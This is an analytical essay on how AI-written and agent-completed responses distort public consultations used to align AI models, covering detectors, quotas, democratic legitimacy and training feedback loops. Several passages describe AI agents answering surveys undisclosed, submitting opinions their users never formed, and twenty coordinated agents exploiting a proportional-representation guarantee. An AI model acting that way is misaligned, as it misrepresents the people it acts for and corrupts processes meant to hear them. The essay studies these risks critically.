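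*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin responded to that research by saying the gap is significant only for texts under 300 words. Nearly every contribution to a public-input process is shorter than that, so the gap would matter there even if Turnitin is right. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

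If 200 of 1,000 honest participants write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of them and 2% of everyone else, it would remove 20 second-language writers and 16 others. A fifth of the participants would account for more than half of the wrongful removals. Showing questions as images or disabling copy and paste could further disadvantage second-language writers, because they could no longer paste a difficult question into a translation tool. Screen-reader software also can't read text in an image.

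Privacy risks also differ between participants. Keystroke logs can capture sentences that people wrote and then deleted, so WULab recommends recording how text was entered but not its content. Someone who wants to criticise their government or religion has more to fear from an identity check than someone with conventional opinions. If such people stay away, the project loses their views, and no flagged response records the loss.

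Removing honest people moves a result in much the same way as adding AI-written responses. If a check removes a share *f* of honest participants, the error is:

error = f × (agreement among those kept − agreement among those removed)

If a check wrongly excludes 7% of human participants, as reCAPTCHA did in Prolific's test, and their agreement rate differs from that of the other participants by 30 points, the result moves by 2.1 points. If 1% of responses are AI-written and differ from the human responses by the same amount, they move the result by only 0.3 points. When AI use is rare, a strict check can distort the result more than the AI responses would. If a third of responses come from chatbots, the check probably does more good than harm.

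Cleaning preference data carries the same risk. Yeh and Li tested a method that reverses a person's choice whenever GPT-4o picks the other answer, and the trained models scored worse on all four datasets than models trained on the uncleaned data. Removing those comparisons instead raised the scores on three of the four. Reversal records people as preferring answers they rejected. In a dataset that links choices to countries, a minority opinion could become false evidence that people in that country agree with the model.

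Quotas can hide these losses. If the survey company replaces a rejected participant with someone of the same age, gender and nationality, the demographic table stays the same. But the replacement may write more fluent English, have a passport and a newer phone, and feel safer about being identified. Organisers could notice the change only if they kept the rejected responses and compared them with the accepted ones by language and country.

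## Whether the results can still be called representative and democratic

A developer needs different evidence to claim that the results of a public-input process are representative than to claim that they are democratic. Representativeness is a statistical matter, but democratic legitimacy is a judgement about how people ought to make decisions. An opinion poll can be accurate without giving the people it describes any say, and an election can be legitimate even if the voters were older and richer than the population as a whole.

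### What a quota can show

A quota makes a sample match the population on a few characteristics, usually age, gender and region. Kirk and colleagues matched PRISM's British and American samples to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but still found some skew when they compared the samples with recent census data. Participants in the full dataset all speak English and tend to be white, Western and educated.

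Even a perfect match fixes only part of the possible error. If group *g* makes up a share *w* of the population, the error in an average is:

error = the sum over all groups of w × [(recorded view − recruits' view) + (recruits' view − group's view)]

A quota sets only how much each group counts toward the result. The answers submitted for a group can still differ from its recruits' own answers, and those can differ from the views of the whole group. The first difference is zero when all recruits answer for themselves, but chatbots and agents can make it large. The second is an old problem for pollsters, because people who join panels may think differently from others of their age.

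Suppose 60% of people over 65 support a rule, but only 50% of those who join panels do. Chatbots then answer for some of the panel members and raise the recorded support to 58%. This figure is only two points too low because the chatbots' eight-point error happened to offset most of the panel's ten-point error. The organisers couldn't know this or expect the errors to offset each other on the next question. Even with a nearly correct percentage, the people whose answers came from chatbots still had no say.

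The political theorist Hanna Pitkin would have called a quota a form of descriptive representation, in which representatives resemble the people they stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, resemblance can mean looking like them, having common interests or sharing some of their experiences. Organisers measure age and gender because they can, and hope that people who match on these will also share interests and experiences. When an AI agent answers from a 70-year-old's account, organisers record the person's age but don't capture their interests and experiences.

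Demographic details are a poor guide to one person's judgement. In PRISM, people from different backgrounds asked language models nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, and still preferred different answers. An agent that knows only a person's age, gender and country therefore has little basis for predicting that person's answers. *Who Answered This Survey?*, an essay on AI in opinion research, cites evidence that when models answer from a demographic profile, their answers vary too little and often misrepresent how opinions relate to one another.

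A good average can also hide a loss for one group. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. A panel of 100 white participants produced higher average satisfaction across the population than a representative panel of the same size, but it left non-white people worse off. Organisers who check a contaminated dataset only by its overall results could miss the same kind of harm.

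### What democratic legitimacy requires

Philosophers developed most theories of legitimacy for states, which can force people to obey. A chatbot's developer has no such power, and users can often switch to another product, so these theories apply to AI projects only by analogy. The theories also differ on where legitimacy comes from, so AI-written responses damage it more under some theories than under others.

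*Political Legitimacy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that theories of political participation accept a decision as legitimate only if everyone concerned could take part equally in the process. Mass submission violates this condition because one organiser speaks thousands of times. Someone who runs 50 agents in a panel of 1,000 also violates it, by getting 50 votes and taking the places of 50 other people. A panel member who sends one agent still has only one vote, although that vote may not reflect anyone's opinion. People who use AI to help write their responses also have one vote each, but those with better tools may write more persuasive statements. Educated people have always had an advantage in writing persuasively, and a chatbot may reduce that advantage as easily as increase it.

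Some theorists judge a procedure by its results. One of their arguments for democracy is the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is even more likely to be right. But the theorem assumes that people judge independently. If 101 independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one chatbot that is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right only 60% of the time. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful for many questions about how an AI should behave.

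Pure proceduralists think that a fair democratic procedure makes its outcome legitimate, whatever it is. On their view, contamination by AI-written responses does harm even when it leaves the final list of rules unchanged. The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain why democracy is preferable. One reply is that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. On this account, an agent that clicks at random is a problem even though it favours no side, because it gives no weight to the person whose place it fills.

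If equal treatment has to be public, people also need some reason to believe in it. *Who Answered This Survey?* cites a March 2026 poll by the survey company Verasight in which 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI bots were answering surveys used to inform public decisions. Organizers may therefore have to prove that bots did not answer, even when none did.

Deliberative theories add that people should reason together. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists several conditions for this. Participants need relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, they should aim at the common good, and the outcome should be traceable to the discussion.

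The three alignment projects involved little exchange between participants that AI could damage. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and PRISM's participants talked only to language models. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that groups who deliberate may reach different conclusions from people questioned one at a time.

In processes where people deliberate, AI assistance may help someone who struggles with words make a good argument. An AI agent can also contribute a good argument, but if another participant refutes it, the person the agent represents learns nothing. Mass submissions mostly repeat arguments and take up attention that other contributions deserved.

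Representatives also need authorisation, an accepted way of gaining the standing to act for others. They are accountable if the people they represent can punish them or make them respond. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points out that accountability can also mean explaining what one did and why.

Nobody authorised the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI to speak for other Americans. Some theorists accept selection by lottery as authorisation, but people who sign up for paid surveys have chosen themselves. The participants did have the authority to speak for themselves, but an AI-written response can lack even that. A person who submits an AI-assisted answer has at least authorised the text, but in the Californian air-quality dispute, three of the five people who replied to the regulator said they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names, so apparently they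 had not authorised them.

An agent that a panel member sends to answer a survey is harder to classify. *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a hypothetical store manager in Miami who starts a survey for $2.50, reaches an open-ended question and tells the agent in his browser to finish. He has authorised it to earn his fee, but it is much less clear that he has authorised it to state his politics. He could hardly explain its answers if asked a week later.

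### When a person approves an AI-written text

One defence of AI-assisted responses is that people can express their views in words they didn't write. A witness can testify through an interpreter, and someone can take a position by signing a form letter. By this reasoning, a participant who reads an AI-written statement about chatbots and agrees with it has also expressed their own view.

The usual reply is that an interpreter starts from something the witness said, whereas a chatbot can supply the opinion as well as the words. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with AI agents rather than with people approving a draft. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users. Some agents wrote an opinion from a stored profile of the user, and others interviewed the user about the topic first. The opinions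 written from profiles were more alike. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is ...".

Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own typical view may be replacing what the agent knows about its user. Opinions were no more distinctive when the profile contained more information. Agents hosted elsewhere, presumably running on a wider range of models, were no more varied. But the comparison is fairly weak because only 33 of the opinions followed an interview. People who hold similar views should also produce similar opinions.

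People's approval of an AI-written response may also mean little. In Wu's experiment, people rarely noticed when he presented an answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. If people defend an opinion they just rejected, their agreement with a fluent draft is weak evidence that they already held that view. The experiment also weakens the critics' case, because it suggests that people's unaided choices may be less settled than they appear in a dataset.

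The form-letter comparison also fails because officials can recognise a form letter, whereas a chatbot's varied wording makes it look as if each sender had reached the same argument independently.

The defence is therefore strongest when the person had a view before the chatbot wrote anything. Organisers can encourage this by asking for a short answer first. *Who Answered This Survey?* suggests that when there are signs of an agent, the survey should ask for just two or three words on what matters most to the respondent. The respondent could then use a chatbot to expand those words, and the organisers would keep both versions. The essay also proposes spoken answers of about fifteen seconds, which take less effort than typing and are harder to delegate. Nobody appears to have tested either idea in a public-input process.

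### Agents that act with permission

Some go further and argue that people should be able to openly use AI agents to take part on their behalf. Few people affected by a decision have time to study it, and elected representatives know little about any one voter. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that knows their opinions and votes on each proposed law accordingly. Lavi presents this as a return to direct democracy.

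The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives the idea some support. Participants rated three ways to set an AI safety budget: giving their views to a single AI system, being represented by agents, and joining the discussion in person. Using agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the first and third methods, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction. But most participants preferred to take part themselves, and perceived fairness doesn't show that the agents represented them well.

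Consent is a problem if it is too general. On Habermolt, an agent can join discussions at intervals its user has set, and the user may not know about most of these discussions. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking. Until the agent reviews the statement, the record contains a preference that neither the agent nor its user has formed. Users can correct everything their agent submits, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them, which gives them some control if they read it.

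Agents would also have to represent people accurately and have equal influence. Mansbridge describes a model of representation in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims, so they don't have to monitor or punish that person. Opinions on Habermolt were similar, so it is risky to assume that an agent shares the aims of the person it represents. In thousands of simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the outcome if they spoke later or were built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, and less if they were built on Mistral Large. If this holds outside simulations, a person's influence could depend on which company's product they use.

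Even a perfectly accurate agent would leave its user out of the discussion. People in the study by Anthis and colleagues changed their minds more when they took part directly than when an agent spoke for them. In an earlier experiment, agents representing simulated people drafted rules on swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, whereas one would expect people to disagree about a contested policy. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget.

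Rousseau believed that nobody can represent another person's will, which would rule out both agents and parliaments. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues more narrowly that democracy owes each citizen a justification, and that citizens are more than sources of information for finding the right answer. An agent can collect a user's preferences and receive the reasons for a decision, but the user doesn't hear those reasons. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) similarly argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should make it easier for people to deliberate without replacing their choices. Anthis and colleagues also recommend using agents to amplify human input instead of replacing it.

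Agents seem acceptable for consultations that people would otherwise miss, if users choose the topic and can check what an agent submitted. This does not excuse using an undisclosed agent in a paid survey. Lavi, Low and Anthis all describe systems where everyone knows agents are taking part.

### Models trained on earlier models' opinions

Developers ask the public partly because they don't want to impose their own choices. If chatbots write some of the answers, the output of earlier models can be counted as public opinion and shape the next model. The danger is easy to exaggerate, and its size depends on how developers use the answers.

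Suppose developers train each new model to agree with a position as often as the recorded answers do. Suppose also that 40% of people agree, the current model agrees 70% of the time, and chatbots write 20% of the answers. The next model will then agree 46% of the time (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%), and the one after that about 41%. Each consultation removes four-fifths of the remaining gap between the model and the public, because people still write four-fifths of the answers.

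People may also adopt the opinions of the chatbots they use. If their opinions move a tenth of the way towards the current model's before each new consultation, people and models both settle at about 44%. That is nearly four points from where public opinion started, and a later consultation would correctly measure the changed opinion.

The outcome is worse if developers train each model to follow the majority. Suppose 45% of people agree with a position, the current model always agrees with it, and chatbots supply 10% of the answers. Recorded agreement is then 50.5%, so developers train the next model to agree as well. If nothing else changes, the next consultation gives the same result, and the false majority can last indefinitely. With the same share of chatbot answers, a position that 40% of people support would reach only 46%.

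No alignment project has published evidence that this has happened. The argument also doesn't apply when models openly write candidate answers or apply principles during training, because people can still judge the results. Undisclosed AI answers are more dangerous because they replace people's judgements. A project could test for the problem by asking the current model the same questions and comparing its answers with the public's. Close agreement wouldn't prove contamination, but it would be a reason to repeat the consultation in person with a small group.

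### How democratic the projects were

A sceptic might say that contamination can't do much harm to these projects' democratic standing because they had little to begin with. Developers chose the questions, the participants and the method of combining answers, and they were free to ignore the results. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that democratic approaches may be democratic in name only, depending on how they turn people's input into rules. It adds that Constitutional AI and training on human preferences work equally well with rules chosen by experts. Using either technique therefore doesn't show who chose the rules.

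Kirk and colleagues make a similar admission about PRISM, writing that "participation remains thin" because the people whose feedback trains language models usually don't share in the profits. They add that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". PRISM's participants were asked, but publishing their answers as a research dataset doesn't oblige any developer to consider them.

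Collective Constitutional AI shows how much the organisers' choices can matter. Two proposals that most participants supported are missing from the public constitution, according to Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation. One was that an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities (56% for, 25% against), and the other was that it should actively address historical injustices (58% for, 27% against). Both failed because the project required agreement across opinion groups. That rule is a defensible way to protect minorities, but a simple majority vote would have been defensible too, and the participants didn't choose between them.

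The site also reports that the organisers' 2023 projects fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies. They took place only online and only in the United States, and it was unclear what effect they would have. In a separate project that June, about 1,000 Americans ranked the AI risks that most worried them. OpenAI acted as a "committed audience" and promised to keep exploring public input, but its published reply named no specific steps.

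The organisers presented these projects as pilots. Divya Siddarth, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told the site that they wanted to show it could be done. Her organisation took no money from the developers and kept editorial control. OpenAI's later collective alignment study led to some changes in its Model Spec, so developers haven't always ignored the answers. Still, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that democratic governance of alignment doesn't seem to have been "meaningfully adopted".

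Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites the Anthropic experiment as showing that public constitutions can be at least as legitimate as developers' own. The experiment compared the two models' behaviour, such as their bias and test scores, which can't establish legitimacy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* more cautiously treats the public model's performance as suggesting a way towards more democratic alignment.

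*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a better test, based on who takes part at each stage, which design decisions are open to them and how their input changes the outcome. The three alignment projects opened only a few stages to the public, and none gave participants control over the final model.

*AI in Deliberative Democracy*, by Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere, uses a common division of legitimacy into input (who takes part), throughput (how open and accountable the process is) and output (how good the results are). AI-written responses mainly damage input legitimacy, while a developer's freedom to ignore the answers weakens the other two. Solving one problem wouldn't solve the other, because a developer could remove every agent without becoming answerable to participants, or promise to adopt results that still include false votes.

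Contamination by AI-written responses matters even though the sceptics are right that the projects' democratic claim was limited. If participants can't choose the questions or enforce the result, their only power is to answer sincerely. Contamination would also give a developer an excuse to dismiss an answer it disliked.

### Open use of AI in public deliberation

AI can have a large role in a process without anyone being misled about who said what. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, describes a pilot for OpenAI's grant programme in which 100 Americans were asked how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. A language model predicted how much each participant would agree with statements they had never seen, and wrote new statements that groups of participants might support. The process then chose five statements to represent the whole range of opinion.

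The researchers designed the selection to give proportional representation. With 100 participants and five statements, any 20 people who share a view have a claim to one statement. If all 20 would rate some statement at or above a given level, the process must assign at least one of them a statement which that person rates at or above that level. The guarantee holds if the model's predictions are perfect, and the researchers tested the accuracy of those predictions separately.

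They then showed the five statements to another 100 Americans and assigned 20 people to each. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their opinion perfectly and 18 said it mostly did. An organiser can't run this check on undisclosed AI writing.

Hidden agents could exploit the same guarantee. Twenty agents coordinated to give the same opinion would count as a minority that deserved its own statement. The second survey would probably expose them, as long as the people in it answered for themselves. If no real person agreed with the agents' statement, about 20 people in the second survey would have been dissatisfied. In fact, all but seven said their statement mostly or perfectly captured their view.

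An open process can still be unfair. Weinberg warns that automated summaries can drop uncommon views. In Weinberg's example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan describe its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might reduce these to "community impact" or leave them out, so anyone relying on it would miss those concerns even though the 200 people had raised them directly. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes.

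Little evidence yet shows that openly offered AI tools make participation more equal. Östling and colleagues surveyed deliberation platforms, and six of the 12 that replied used AI. Of the four that answered a question about inclusiveness, three strongly agreed that AI improved it, but none supplied evidence, and one of the three had only planned its measures. One platform, Assembl, offers a chatbot that helps citizens write comments. Everyone on the platform can use it, and readers know it exists, so it is easier to defend than private help that only some people use.

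### Which claims survive contamination

Organisers can make weaker claims than "the public decided", and some of these can still be true when AI wrote much of the input. In an exploratory project, organisers claim only that certain ideas came up and deserve study. In a consultation, they claim that people had a chance to comment and that somebody considered the comments. In a representative survey, they make a claim about how many people hold a view. If they claim a democratic mandate, they mean that the result has authority because those affected had an equal say.

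| Claim | AI-assisted responses | Agent-completed responses | Mass submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Survives, but unusual ideas may be missing | Survives as a list of ideas, not as evidence that people hold them | Survives if organisers treat it as one source |
| Consultation | Survives if people agreed with what they sent | Survives if real contributions still get attention | Survives if organisers consider each argument once |
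| Representative survey | Survives if the views were people's own | Survives only if the possible error is too small to matter | Fails unless organisers can remove the false responses |
| Democratic mandate | Can survive if everyone had an equal say | Fails unless people authorised the agents under equal rules | Fails |

Organisers of a representative survey can trust a lopsided result if they have good reason to believe that AI wrote few of the responses, but they should report a close result as uncertain.

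The number of responses matters less in a consultation, because its value lies in the arguments and experiences people contribute. After officials removed the bot responses from the UK vaping consultation, they could still have learned something from the rest. But a consultation can fail if AI-written text takes up so much of the organisers' time that nobody reads the other responses. An invented experience is also worse than a borrowed argument, because organisers can judge an argument on its merits but have to trust that an experience happened.

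Exploratory research can tolerate the most AI-written responses, unless it studies what people are like. A developer looking for neglected risks can use a good suggestion even if an agent wrote it. But agents could create or erase a difference between Brazilians and Italians, which would mislead a researcher comparing the two. PRISM and Community Alignment serve partly as research into what people are like, so they need sincere answers even though neither claims a democratic mandate.

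None of the three alignment projects could have had a democratic mandate, even without contamination, because participants had no authority over the developer. Future projects could come closer if participants helped set the questions and the developer committed to adopting the results or explaining publicly why it didn't. They would also need to show that each vote came from a different person who meant it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a constitution that people keep revising, and doesn't claim that its process is final. Regular revision would make a contaminated result easier to correct, as long as the organisers keep enough records to detect the contamination and the same agents don't take part in the next round.
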